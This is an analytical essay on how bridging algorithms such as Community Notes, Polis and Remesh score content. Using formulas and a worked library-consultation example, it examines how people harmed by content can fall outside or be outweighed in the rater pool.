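# Who rates and who is harmed in bridging systems

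## How bridging scores are computed and where harmed people can fall outside them

A bridging system selects or ranks content by whether it wins approval from people who usually disagree. Under the simplest bridging rule, a post that both political parties like ranks above a post that only one of them likes. The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the corrections, and X shows a correction to the public only if raters with differing views find it helpful. Meta runs a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Polis and Remesh, two platforms for large public consultations, apply the same idea to participants' comments on a policy question. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe the goal as greater mutual understanding and trust across divides. They contrast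 bridging with ranking by engagement, where a post can rise because people similar to the viewer like it, regardless of what everyone else thinks.

Each of these systems computes a bridging score from the ratings of a group of people, the rater pool, which need not include the people whom the content affects. Suppose that a post blames a measles outbreak on an immigrant community of a few hundred families in one city. A volunteer writes a note linking to the health department's finding that the outbreak began elsewhere. Forty people rate the note, none of them from the community. Meanwhile, some of the families lose work and some receive threats. The note's score reflects this harm only if the score would have been different had the post not harmed the families. The note could be published even if its score doesn't reflect the harm.

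### The Community Notes model

X launched the feature in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the model behind it. The ratings form a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, most of it empty. An entry is 1 if the rater found the note helpful and 0 if not; the current version also has 0.5 for "somewhat helpful". The model predicts each entry as

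$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\hat{r}_{un}$ is the predicted rating of note $n$ by rater $u$. The global mean $\mu$ stands for how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept $i_u$ for how lenient this particular rater is. The rater factor $f_u$ places the rater on a line that the software learns from past ratings, the axis of disagreement, and the note factor $f_n$ places the note on the same line. When the two factors have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating; when the signs differ, it lowers it. What remains is the note intercept $i_n$, the part of a note's approval that neither leniency nor viewpoint explains. This intercept alone decides publication.

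The software infers which side raters are on from their past ratings. Meta's *community notes* site explains this with three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five football notes helpful and Maria rates all five unhelpful, so Maria probably sees football differently. If all three later rate a new football note helpful, Maria's rating is the informative one because she disagreed with the other two before.

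The software picks the values that minimise

$$E + 0.15\,I + 0.03\,F$$

Here $E$ is the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted ratings. $I$ is the sum of the squared intercepts, including $\mu$, and $F$ is the sum of the squared factors, so the last two terms penalise large values. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts at 0.15, five times the 0.03 penalty on factors. The model therefore explains as much approval as it can by viewpoint, and the note's intercept reflects only what is left.

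Invented numbers show the effect. Let $\mu$ be 0.5, let every rater be equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and let raters sit at either +1 or −1 on the axis. If both camps rate a note helpful, an exact fit requires $i_n = 0.5$ and $f_n = 0$. If the +1 camp rates it helpful and the −1 camp rates it unhelpful, the fit is $i_n = 0$ and $f_n = 0.5$. If only the +1 camp rates the note, and likes it, then any pair with $i_n + f_n = 0.5$ fits, and the penalties break the tie: the cheapest pair is an intercept of about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.42. One-sided enthusiasm thus earns the note very little. (The real procedure trades fit against penalty, so its values come out somewhat smaller.)

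In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its intercept was 0.40 or more and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or less. Notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings". *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who work on Community Notes at X, still gives 0.40 as the typical upper threshold. It also reports that the production version still uses a single axis, that Meta's system uses the same kind of model, and that X adds other components around the core calculation to counter abuse.

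### The Polis product and the Remesh minimum

Polis sorts participants into groups instead of placing them on a continuous line. Participants vote on one another's comments, and the software fills in the missing votes, projects the result onto a plane and clusters people who voted alike. Remesh usually starts from groups that the organisers choose beforehand. Participants give demographic information when they join, and the platform computes the share of each group that agrees with each statement. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes this process in a dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The United Nations has run more than 60 such dialogues, including in Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti.

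Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging*, put both scores into one notation. Let $G_1, \dots, G_k$ be the groups and let $a_h(x)$ be the share of group $G_h$ that approves of comment $x$. Then

$$\text{Polis}(x) = a_1(x)\times a_2(x)\times \dots \times a_k(x), \qquad \text{Remesh}(x) = \min\{a_1(x), \dots, a_k(x)\}$$

Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates and calls the result group-aware consensus. If half of one group and three quarters of another approve of a comment, the product is 3/8, while the minimum of the two rates is 1/2.

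Neither formula includes group size. A cluster of thirty people counts as much as a cluster of three thousand, and if nobody in the small cluster approves, both scores are zero. The product also favours small groups. Blair and colleagues give an example in which two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of participants, and 60 per cent of all participants approve of a comment. The minimum is highest when 60 per cent of each group approves. The product is highest when everyone in the smaller group approves and only three sevenths of the larger group do, which gives about 0.43, compared with 0.36 when both groups approve at the same rate.

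This strongly protects a small group, provided that the software or the organiser has recognised it as a group. Blair and colleagues' main complaint about both platforms is that dividing the participants in only one way may miss important cleavages. To score a comment, they propose splitting the participants into those who approve and those who disapprove of each of the other comments, scoring the comment across each split, and averaging the results. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a related worry about groups fixed in advance, which is that a statement scored as bridging two political camps can be wrongly taken to represent everyone.

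### What raters judge, and the two errors

Contributors to Community Notes rate the note, not the post. In the 2022 system, they judged whether a note gave helpful context or clarification about the post or the issues it raised. X still asks them how helpful they think a note is. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, its raters choose between "helpful" and "not helpful" and may add reasons, such as whether the note is relevant, easy to understand or neutral in its language. Polis participants vote to agree or disagree. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes how Remesh participants write a response to a prompt, vote on whether they agree with other people's responses, and pick the one they prefer from pairs. None of these questions is about harm, though a rater may give any of these answers because of harm to somebody.

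A note's helpfulness rating doesn't necessarily reflect how much harm the post does. A rater may find the measles note clumsy or combative and rate it unhelpful while the post continues to do harm. Or raters on both sides may rate it helpful because they dislike false claims about disease, without considering the families. The note then appears and protects the families, which is a good result, but its score would have been the same if the post had hurt no one.

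A bridging system can fail an affected person by publishing something harmful, such as a note that corrects one rumour about the community by repeating another, or by withholding something protective, such as the health department's finding. Wojcik and colleagues chose deliberately between these kinds of error, though they were considering note quality and not harm to third parties. They prioritised avoiding false positives over avoiding false negatives because showing a bad note publicly carried risks for the community and for Twitter's reputation, so they penalised the intercepts heavily.

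Most notes therefore stay hidden. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024 and found that X had displayed 10.0 per cent of them. Of the displayed notes, 30.2 per cent later disappeared. After a note went up, contributors with views opposed to its author's rated it more negatively, and by the study's counterfactual estimates these ratings account for a substantial part of the disappearances. These figures don't measure mistakes, since many hidden notes surely deserve to stay hidden. But even a protective note stays hidden unless it gains agreement from both sides, and it has to keep that agreement to remain on display.

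In Wojcik and colleagues' field experiments, people who saw notes on posts were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost them than people who did not, an effect that is lost when a note never appears. Their surveys also showed some advantage for bridging over simple voting. Democrats found the notes selected by the model helpful about three percentage points more often than those selected by the baseline methods, and Republicans about ten points more often. But Wojcik and colleagues asked Twitter users about helpfulness and belief, and left out posts that broke Twitter's policies or used forms of persuasion that might cause harm. Leaving those posts out was a sensible way to treat respondents, though it removed many of the posts for which the effect on a targeted group (the group that a post is about and may demean or endanger) would matter most.

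### Where an affected person can stand

Affected people can form their own opinion cluster, be in the pool of raters without forming one, or be outside the pool. The scoring formulas treat these three cases very differently.

If the families from the measles example form their own cluster on Polis, or if an organiser on Remesh names them as a segment, they have something close to a veto over what gets published. A comment that calls for their children to be kept out of school scores zero if all of them reject it, however popular it is elsewhere. But being a separate group does little to help them get a comment that defends them published. If every family approves of such a comment and a tenth of the other cluster does, the product and the minimum both come to 0.1.

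Affected people who take part but have no cluster of their own are in a weaker position, because if they are spread over two large clusters, they lower each cluster's approval rate, and therefore the score, only a little. Community Notes has no clusters, so their influence depends on whether the learned axis separates them from the other raters. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) describes the dimension that X's algorithm infers as ideological. A rater from the targeted group may sit near the middle of that dimension. If she rates a harmful note unhelpful, the viewpoint term cannot explain her rating, because her factor is close to zero. Her rating then slightly lowers the intercept, as one of forty ratings, or becomes part of the model's unexplained error.

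A second axis might represent harmed people whom the first one misses. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding one, but the error on held-out ratings fell only from 0.076 to 0.073, too little to justify it on so small a dataset. That decision was reasonable for prediction. But the error is averaged over all ratings, so a small group hardly affects it, and we can infer little from the modest gain about whether a second axis would have mattered to that group. Much more data is now available. Chuai and colleagues fitted 200 dimensions to about 35 million ratings, although they did so to compare raters within the existing data, not to score new notes.

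After a provisional round of scoring, the 2022 system also dropped every rater whose early ratings matched the provisional labels less than 66 per cent of the time. Together with a similar test for people who wrote notes, this filter removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. It was meant to keep out careless or malicious raters, but it had little way to distinguish them from conscientious raters who regularly dissented from what the two main camps agreed on.

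Some people affected by a post cannot rate the notes on it. To join on X, a contributor needs at least six months of activity, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). Meta requires contributors to be over 18, with an account in good standing that is more than six months old, and counts their ratings only after they have submitted ten. As of September 2026, they must also live in the United States or in one of sixteen Latin American countries where Meta is testing sign-up but does not yet publish notes. Yet any public post visible in the United States can receive a note, wherever its author lives. Americans can therefore rate a note on a post about a minority in Kenya, while nobody living in Kenya can.

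People outside Meta's pool can ask for a note on a post and can like or dislike a published note, but their ratings don't affect whether it stays up. A person whose post receives a note can also demand a further review, in which different contributors judge the note again and can take it down. Meta describes no matching right for the people the post is about. In the measles example, the person who spread the rumour can contest a note on the post, but if no note appears, the families can only request one.

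### Why identical ratings give identical scores

These positions are all consequences of a simple fact about the calculation, and the argument from it runs as follows.

1. A bridging score is a function of the pool's ratings. (For Remesh, add the group labels that participants supply.) The formulas have no other input.
2. Take two situations in which every rater gives the same ratings throughout. In one of them the measles post costs several families their livelihoods; in the other it does nothing to them.
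3. The inputs are the same, so the scores are the same.
4. The score therefore registers the harm only if the harm changes somebody's rating.

Harm can influence what a bridging system publishes in only three ways: through the affected person's own rating, through other raters' concern for that person, or through a rule outside the score.

Blair and colleagues, who set out to improve on Polis and Remesh, require a bridging measure to satisfy anonymity, meaning that no score may change if participants swap their complete sets of votes. They defend this condition as a form of "one person, one vote", and it is hard to fault as a safeguard against favouritism. But it means that the measure still cannot give a vote extra weight because the person who cast it will be hurt.

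Harm affects a note's score most directly through the affected person's own rating. That rating can come close to vetoing the note if the person belongs to a separate cluster of raters, but it has no effect if they are outside the rating pool. Harm can also raise the score. If threats drive the families off the platform, their negative ratings of a harmful note disappear too, and the note's score may rise as a result.

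Other raters' concern can have a much larger effect, since it can change the ratings of a whole pool. It does so only if those raters know of the harm and let it affect their answers about helpfulness or agreement. The scale also limits how much concern each rater can express. A rater who finds the measles note mildly useful and one who believes it may prevent an assault can each give at most a 1, so the severity of the harm affects the score only through the number of people it persuades.

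Some rules apply to notes regardless of how raters score them. Meta removes notes that break its Community Standards, which forbid bullying, harassment and the exposure of private details, and it removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm. X lets anyone report a note that violates its rules. Such rules mainly correct one of the two errors, because they remove harmful content, but Meta and X describe no rule that publishes a protective note when raters have failed to agree on it. The rules also require somebody to decide what counts as harm. Meta adopted Community Notes on the ground that it should not be the arbiter of truth, but it takes back more of that role as it relies more on outside rules to protect affected people.

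Bridging systems can still account for harm. Raters may care a good deal about people unlike themselves, and the score will reflect that concern when raters on both sides share it. The same argument applies to a majority vote or an average of star ratings, which also depend only on the ratings submitted. Bridging differs in how it weighs those ratings. It gives the most credit to agreement between camps that usually oppose each other, which helps a small targeted group when both camps are well disposed toward it and hurts the group when they share a prejudice against it. Whether bridging helps or hurts the group on a given post depends on the raters' attitudes, which the formula cannot determine.

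## A worked example: a prejudice that left and right share

The best-known objection to bridging made on behalf of the people it could harm comes from two of its advocates, Ovadya and Thorburn. They pointed out in 2023 that some people on the political left and some on the right probably share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. Content that expresses the prejudice then wins approval from both sides, so a bridging system promotes it. They concluded that bridging may be "too neutral a goal" and that designers may need to constrain the kinds of bridging a system encourages, but they did not specify the constraints. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, used the same objection in its 2026 advice on community notes.

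The problem's severity depends on whether the minority takes part and how the software groups people. A small invented example shows how much each matters.

### One hundred residents and two comments

Suppose a city consults its residents about a new library. One hundred people vote on one another's comments: 45 on the left, 45 on the right, and ten from the immigrant community that the measles post blamed. One comment says the library should turn away the community's families because they spread disease. Thirty-six of the 45 people on each side approve of this ban, and none of the ten do. Another comment says the library should open on Sundays, and 60 per cent of each group approves of it.

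If the software finds two clusters and the ten are split evenly between them, each cluster has 50 members, of whom 36 approve of the ban and 30 of Sunday opening. The Polis product is 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.52 for the ban and 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 for Sunday opening, so the ban ranks higher. The table gives the scores for this case and two others, with the ban's score first in each cell.

| Where the ten are | Polis product | Product with smoothing | Remesh minimum |
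|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly between two clusters | 0.52 / 0.36 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Absent | 0.64 / 0.36 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.80 / 0.60 |
| In a third cluster of their own | 0 / 0.22 | 0.05 / 0.21 | 0 / 0.60 |

Polis smooths approval rates to correct for clusters with few votes. If $A$ of the $R$ cluster members who voted on a comment approve of it, Polis uses $(A+1)/(R+2)$ as the approval rate instead of $A/R$.

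The ban wins in the first two rows and loses in the third, whichever formula we use. In the first row, the ten all vote against the ban and lower its score from 0.64 to 0.52, which is not enough to make it lose. The ban still wins if all ten are in the left-hand cluster, since its product is still 0.52 and its minimum is 0.65, against a minimum of 0.60 for Sunday opening. If the community always divides evenly between the clusters, it would need 30 voters, a quarter of a pool of 120, to bring the ban level with Sunday opening. A plain count of approvals has the same break-even point, because when both clusters approve of a comment at the same rate, the product is the square of the overall approval rate, and bridging ranks comments exactly as a majority vote would.

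Bridging can also do worse than a majority vote. Suppose a third comment asks the library to hire someone who speaks the community's language. All 45 people on the left approve of it, as do all ten members of the community and 18 people on the right, for a total of 73 approvals, one more than the ban. If the ten are split evenly between the two clusters, the comment's approval rates are 1 in the left cluster and 0.46 in the right. Their product is 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the ban, and their minimum is 0.46, compared with 0.72. Both bridging scores rank the ban higher, reversing the order given by a simple count, because the prejudice has support on both sides while the remedy has support mainly on one.

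With two groups, the choice between the product and the minimum matters little. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses the minimum of two groups' approval rates as its bridging score and reports that, on Polis data, it closely tracks the product. With three clusters, the two formulas can rank proposals differently. Suppose that four of the ten approve of the ban after all, perhaps because they blame other families in the community for the outbreak. The product for the ban rises to 0.26, above Sunday opening at 0.22. Under the minimum, the ban scores 0.40 and still loses to Sunday opening at 0.60; it would win only if at least seven of the ten approved. The minimum therefore gives a recognised minority a stronger veto, because strong support elsewhere can't make up for its opposition.

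### Whether the software finds the third cluster

So the outcome depends mostly on whether the ten have a cluster to themselves. Polis groups participants into two to five clusters based on their votes on all the comments, choosing the number that separates people most cleanly. If the ten vote like their neighbours on opening hours, parking and the children's section, their shared opposition to the ban may be too small a part of their voting record to give them their own cluster.

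Small changes in the clustering procedure can greatly change a comment's score. Blair and colleagues checked their implementation of the Polis score against official scores for 371 comments in one consultation. When they used Polis's cluster assignments, their scores matched the official ones almost exactly. When they clustered the same participants themselves, the two rankings were still similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the score of at least one comment changed by 0.565. The main difference was that Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive, whereas they clustered everyone once at the end. That change is larger than the difference between 0.52 and 0 that decides the library example.

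Having their own cluster also helps the ten less if few of them have voted on the ban. Across the Polis datasets in PrefLib, a public library of voting data, the median share of comments that participants vote on is 15.5 per cent. At that rate, a group of ten casts one or two votes per comment. Suppose that everyone on the left and right has voted but nobody in the third cluster has. Smoothing sets the missing approval rate to one half, so the ban scores 0.31 and Sunday opening 0.18. One vote against the ban lowers its score only to 0.21, and all ten must vote against it to lower it to 0.05. Smoothing is sensible, because without it one hostile vote in a tiny cluster could sink any comment. But it means that a small group can veto a comment only if many of its members vote on it.

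### The same ratings on Community Notes

Now suppose the hundred people are volunteers on X who rate two notes in the same proportions. One note demeans the community and the other is harmless. How far do the ten lower the first note's intercept?

For a rough answer, assume that the left is at +1 and the right at −1 on the axis of disagreement, that the ten are at 0, that everyone is equally lenient, and that X's filters remove none of the raters. The same share of each side rates the demeaning note helpful, so its factor is zero, and its intercept is close to the share of helpful ratings minus the global mean $\mu$. The intercept is $0.80 - \mu$ without the ten and $0.72 - \mu$ with them. Their ten unanimous objections lower it by 0.08, or by 0.07 if the software applies the penalty on intercepts to every rating separately.

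The ten can change the outcome only if the note's intercept would otherwise have been between 0.40, the publication threshold, and 0.48. With $\mu$ at 0.3, for instance, the demeaning note's intercept drops from 0.50 to 0.42, so X still publishes it. The harmless note's intercept is 0.30, so it stays hidden.

These ten ratings carry no more weight than ten from anyone else near the middle of the axis. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) observe in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology. The estimate of 0.08 may even overstate the effect of the ten ratings. If the ten raters regularly rate notes lower than other people do, the model attributes part of their opposition to their strictness. If they often disagree with the provisional labels, the filter on raters may remove them, and then the intercept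 doesn't move at all.

If the model had a second axis with the ten at −1 and the other ninety at +1, it could attribute the difference between 80 per cent approval and none to viewpoint. The intercept would drop to about $0.40 - \mu$, five times the drop that the ten cause on the single axis, and the harmless note would overtake the demeaning one. The ratings are the same in both calculations, but only with the second axis does the model treat the division between the community and its neighbours as one to bridge.

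### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues use an example from France to show the danger of relying on a single division of the participants. In 2007 researchers asked French voters which presidential candidates they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, was approved of by 47 per cent, and his supporters came from across the political range. When Blair and colleagues clustered these 2,836 voters in the Polis manner, he ranked eleventh out of twelve candidates by the product. Arlette Laguiller ranked first, although fewer voters approved of her and her supporters were more alike than his.

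Their alternative averages the score of a comment $x$ over the splits between approvers and disapprovers of each comment $y$:

$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} b\left(a_{x|y},\ a_{x|\bar{y}};\ w_y\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of comments, $a_{x|y}$ is the share of $y$'s approvers who approve of $x$, $a_{x|\bar{y}}$ is the share of $y$'s disapprovers who do, and $w_y$ is the share of all participants who approve of $y$. The function $b$ is the rule we choose for scoring $x$ across a single split, such as the product or the minimum.

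Blair and colleagues justify the averaging with three axioms:

- Election additivity: if the same people vote on two separate sets of comments, a comment's score for the combined set is the average of its scores for the two sets, weighted by the number of comments in each.
- Anonymity: scores stay the same if participants swap their complete sets of votes.
- Homogeneity: scores stay the same if we replace every participant by the same number of identical copies.

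They prove that a measure satisfies all three if and only if it has the averaged form above.

Anonymity already prevents the rule from giving the ten extra weight for being the people the ban would shut out. Under homogeneity, the ban would also get the same score in a city a thousand times larger, where it would shut out ten thousand people who had voted against it, because only the group's share of the pool matters. Both conditions are reasonable for a voting rule, and most common voting rules satisfy them.

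What averaging does offer the ten is that the software no longer has to recognise them as a cluster. It is enough that some comments separate them from everybody else. How many would it take? Let $q$ be the share of the other comments that do this, and let the rest divide left from right with five of the ten on each side. Use the Polis product to score each split. Across a split between left and right, the ban gets 0.5184, as before. Across a split that isolates the ten, it gets 0.8 × 0 = 0. Sunday opening gets 0.36 in both cases. The ban therefore stays ahead as long as

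$$(1-q)\times 0.5184 > 0.36, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < 0.31$$

The harmless comment would rank above the ban only if nearly a third of the comments separated the community from everyone else. If the community's ten members write a tenth of the comments, and each of those separates them perfectly from everyone else, the ban still ranks higher.

This calculation is a little unfair to the method, because other comments can expose the prejudice too. If the 72 people who support the ban also approve of a second hostile comment, and the other 28 reject both, then the ban has full approval on one side of that split and none on the other, so its product is zero. The 18 people on the left and right who oppose the ban thus help the ten, and when a discussion is full of hostile comments, the comments partly undermine one another. But this doesn't happen when a long discussion about books and parking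 contains only one hostile comment.

### How the choice of rule moves the threshold

Scoring each split by the minimum lowers the threshold from 31 to 17 per cent. The rule that Blair and colleagues develop as a successor to the Polis product raises it to 55 per cent. They call it pairwise disagreement:

$$b = 4w(1-w)\,a_1 a_2$$

where $w$ and $1-w$ are the shares of participants on the two sides of the split and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the approval rates there. The factor $4w(1-w)$ is 1 when the sides are equal and 0.36 when one side has a tenth of the participants. For a group of one in a hundred it is 0.04. Splits that isolate a small group therefore contribute little to the average, even when they are the only splits that reveal the harm.

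The name comes from an equivalent way of computing the score. For every pair of people who approve of a comment, this method finds the share of all comments on which the two vote differently, then adds up these shares. Apart from a constant, the total is the comment's score. A shared prejudice fits this description almost exactly. The ban scores well because its supporters on the left and right disagree about so much else, and each such pair raises its score. The sum leaves out the people who reject the ban.

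Blair and colleagues deliberately left opponents out of their rule. They compare two cases in which a comment has 30 supporters in each of two groups and 40 opponents in total. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all the opponents belong to the larger one, and the Polis product is 0.43. If the groups have 50 members each, the opponents divide evenly and the product is 0.36. So the product is higher when the opposition comes entirely from one group. A possible defense is that opposition from several groups is a worse sign than opposition from one. Work on veto power in voting theory supports the opposite view, that a large group of like-minded, dissatisfied voters should be able to block a proposal. Blair and colleagues found no decisive argument for either view, so their rule does not depend on which group the opponents belong to. This works against the ten, because the strongest sign in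 the data that something is wrong with the ban is that an entire group rejects it.

They also propose a family of averages that runs from the minimum to the plain approval rate. The ten have their best chance under the minimum. Under the plain approval rate, the ban scores 72 per cent and Sunday opening 60, and no pattern of splits can change that order.

One of their suggestions for later work is to let moderators or a language model give less weight to splits from off-topic or empty comments. This could help more than any of these choices, because an organiser could also give extra weight to splits that isolate a vulnerable group. That would break election additivity, which makes every comment count equally, but it would respect anonymity, because the weights belong to comments and not people. This is one way to supply the constraint that Ovadya and Thorburn asked for, though somebody would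 have to decide which groups qualify.

### What the experiments tested

Blair and colleagues examined how stable the rankings were and how broad the winners' support was. Besides the 2007 data, they used approval votes from 2,597 people on the 16 French presidential candidates of 2002. Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30 per cent approval and a varied set of supporters, came first under both the Polis product, computed on a single clustering, and the minimum, averaged over splits. Lionel Jospin, who had 40 per cent approval and a less varied set of supporters, came first under pairwise disagreement, also averaged over splits. On three small datasets, from a poster competition and a choice of university tutorials, the measures mostly agreed.

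To test stability, they deleted votes and compared the resulting rankings with the full-data rankings, running 20 trials at each level of deletion. When the deletions were random, their two measures kept nearly the same order throughout, while the Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once more than half the votes were missing. They then imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show each person. With few votes left, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with the full-data ranking in both elections, so it tended to reverse the order of the candidates, while their own measures remained stable.

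They also scored a real Polis consultation on Seattle's $15 minimum wage, in which 339 participants cast 15.7 per cent of the possible votes on 54 comments. The top comment under the Polis product was a worry that customers would spend less as prices rose, which had 59 per cent approval. The top comment under the averaged minimum was that businesses should not be able to pay less than a livable wage, which had 63 per cent approval and a more varied set of supporters.

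These results are good evidence that averaging over splits is more reliable than a single clustering when votes are sparse, as they nearly always are. That matters to small groups, whose protection on Polis depends on the clustering. But none of the experiments measures results separately for a group that an item harms, so they don't show how often a comment like the ban would win in practice. The stability results also concern whole rankings, and a ranking may be stable even when the estimate for one small group is poor. In the paper's worst-case guarantee for pairwise disagreement, the number of participants needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse cube of the smaller of two quantities, the smallest share of participants on one side of a split and the lowest rate of voting on any comment. If the group's share is the smaller one, halving it multiplies the number of participants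 needed by eight. Blair and colleagues stress that their estimates do much better than this bound in practice.

### Why no formula helps an absent minority

None of these choices matters when the ten don't vote. Blair and colleagues take it as a basic feature of bridging that if one comment has all of another's supporters and some more, it is the more bridging of the two. Without the ten, 54 people in the library example approve of Sunday opening and 72 approve of the ban. If the 54 are all among the 72, any measure with this feature must rank the ban higher, whether it multiplies, takes minimums or averages over a thousand splits. When the ten take part, six people approve of Sunday opening and reject the ban, so this feature no longer settles the order and the choice of formula matters.

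If we gave up the condition, a formula that ranked Sunday opening first would penalise popular proposals in general, not only the cruel one. Identical votes give identical scores, so the formula would also push down a proposal to buy more children's books if the same 72 people approved of it.

The same difficulty limits the constraints a designer might add. A rule that rejects comments with less than 20 per cent approval in at least one cluster stops the ban when the ten have their own cluster, where its approval is zero. The rule doesn't stop the ban when they are split between two clusters or absent, because the lowest approval rate is then 72 or 80 per cent respectively. A rule against comments that demean a group works in all three cases, but only if a moderator reads the comment and recognises that it is demeaning.

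Without such a rule, the absent families depend on their neighbours, and bridging helps them somewhat. In a plain count, 19 of the ban's 72 supporters would have to change their minds for it to fall below Sunday opening. If those who change their minds are all on the same side, 16 are enough under the Polis product and ten under the minimum.

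## Community Notes in thirteen countries: one axis of disagreement

In the library example, the immigrant community's ten objections counted five times as much when the model had an axis that separated the community from its neighbours. So it matters which division the Community Notes software has learned. Wojcik and colleagues tested the model on Americans, most of whom divide between two parties, but X now runs the system worldwide. *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines what the axis stands for in thirteen countries.

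### Comparing the axis with national politics

X publishes every note and rating, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could fit the model themselves. Their data ran to 1 March 2025 and covered 1.9 million notes, 135 million ratings and 1.2 million contributors. They dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 1.45 million notes and 821,250 raters.

X doesn't publicly link contributors' profiles to their ordinary accounts, so the researchers couldn't look up the raters' politics and instead studied the accounts whose posts had received notes. They recorded which members of parliament each account followed and used a statistical method to place accounts that follow the same politicians close together. They used the line that best explains who follows whom as their measure of a country's main political divide. They also placed the accounts on two scales from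 the Global Party Survey, in which experts rate political parties. One runs from left to right, and the other measures hostility to elites and institutions.

They then tested whether an account's political position predicts the sign of the note factor for notes on its posts. If left-leaning raters tend to approve of notes on right-wing posts, and right-leaning raters of notes on left-wing posts, the two sets of notes should fall on opposite sides of the axis. In the United States, 95.0 per cent of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had one sign, and 94.6 per cent of notes on posts by Democratic members had the other.

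Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report the AUC for all thirteen countries. This is the chance that a political scale correctly orders two randomly chosen accounts, one whose notes mostly fall on the positive side of the axis and one whose notes mostly fall on the negative side. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Country | Main political divide | Left–right scale | Anti-elite scale |
|---|---|---|---|
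| Argentina | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Australia | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Brazil | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Canada | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| France | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Israel | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Japan | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Mexico | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Poland | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Spain | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| United Kingdom | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| United States | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

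The main divide predicts the learned axis fairly well in every country, averaging about 0.81. The left–right scale alone does not always predict it well, and in Argentina the anti-elite scale does much better. In Brazil the two scales together reach only 0.77, compared with 0.83 for the main divide, so the axis there must reflect something that neither scale measures. The three figures for the United States are the same, probably because any scale built from two parties puts the accounts in much the same order.

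These results support Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's conclusion that the software captures each country's main political dimension. They apply to accounts that follow at least three members of parliament and to posts that were still online in March 2025. They don't show where members of any ethnic or religious minority fall on the axis, and X publishes no demographic information about contributors that could show this.

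X's core model fits one axis to everybody's ratings rather than a separate axis for each country, and in all thirteen countries notes on right-wing posts fall on the same side of it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to people who rate notes from several countries. Of those who had rated a Japanese note, 59.6 per cent had also rated an American one, while only 7.3 per cent of those who had rated an American note had also rated a Japanese one. American notes thus link the national scales, and a Japanese rater's position may depend partly on her views of American politics. Because the model gives each rater a single number, it cannot represent a division that exists only within Japan separately from the one shared across countries.

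### Notes on the most divisive subjects

Across all countries, X displayed 12.0 per cent of the notes that called a post misleading, but the rate varied greatly by subject. Among American notes, X displayed 39.0 per cent of those about scams, fraud and impersonation, compared with 6.0 per cent of those about presidential candidates and parties and 5.5 per cent of those about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It almost never displayed notes on posts by Kamala Harris's campaign, and at most 3 per cent of Elon Musk's posts with proposed notes displayed one.

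Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the system fails "by design" on the most polarising content. The model gives a note a low intercept when one camp approves of it and the other rejects it, whether or not the note is accurate. This happens more often the more closely a subject coincides with the main political divide. X sets the publication threshold and the penalties, so it decides how much of this content stays unresolved.

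The mechanism is real, but a display rate of 5.5 per cent doesn't show that the system was wrong to withhold the other 94.5 per cent of notes, because notes about a war may be worse than notes about scams. Counting the errors requires knowing which notes deserved publication.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating raters and notes with known true values, then running X's published code on the ratings. When each of 2,000 honest raters rated each of 2,000 notes, only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes stayed hidden. When the ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, more than 40 per cent of helpful notes stayed hidden in every condition with honest raters, and more than 80 per cent did when raters differed widely in leniency. The simulated raters divided along one axis, so the model's assumption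 about how they disagreed was correct. Scarce ratings may therefore explain many of the missing notes that might otherwise be blamed on polarisation.

In *The trust-consensus paradox*, De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) judged by hand the 25 notes with the most votes from the debate around the 2024 American election. They did this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. They considered 11 of the notes accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. The sample is tiny and the judgments are the analysts' own. Still, these notes had plenty of ratings, so a shortage of ratings can't explain why so few were published.

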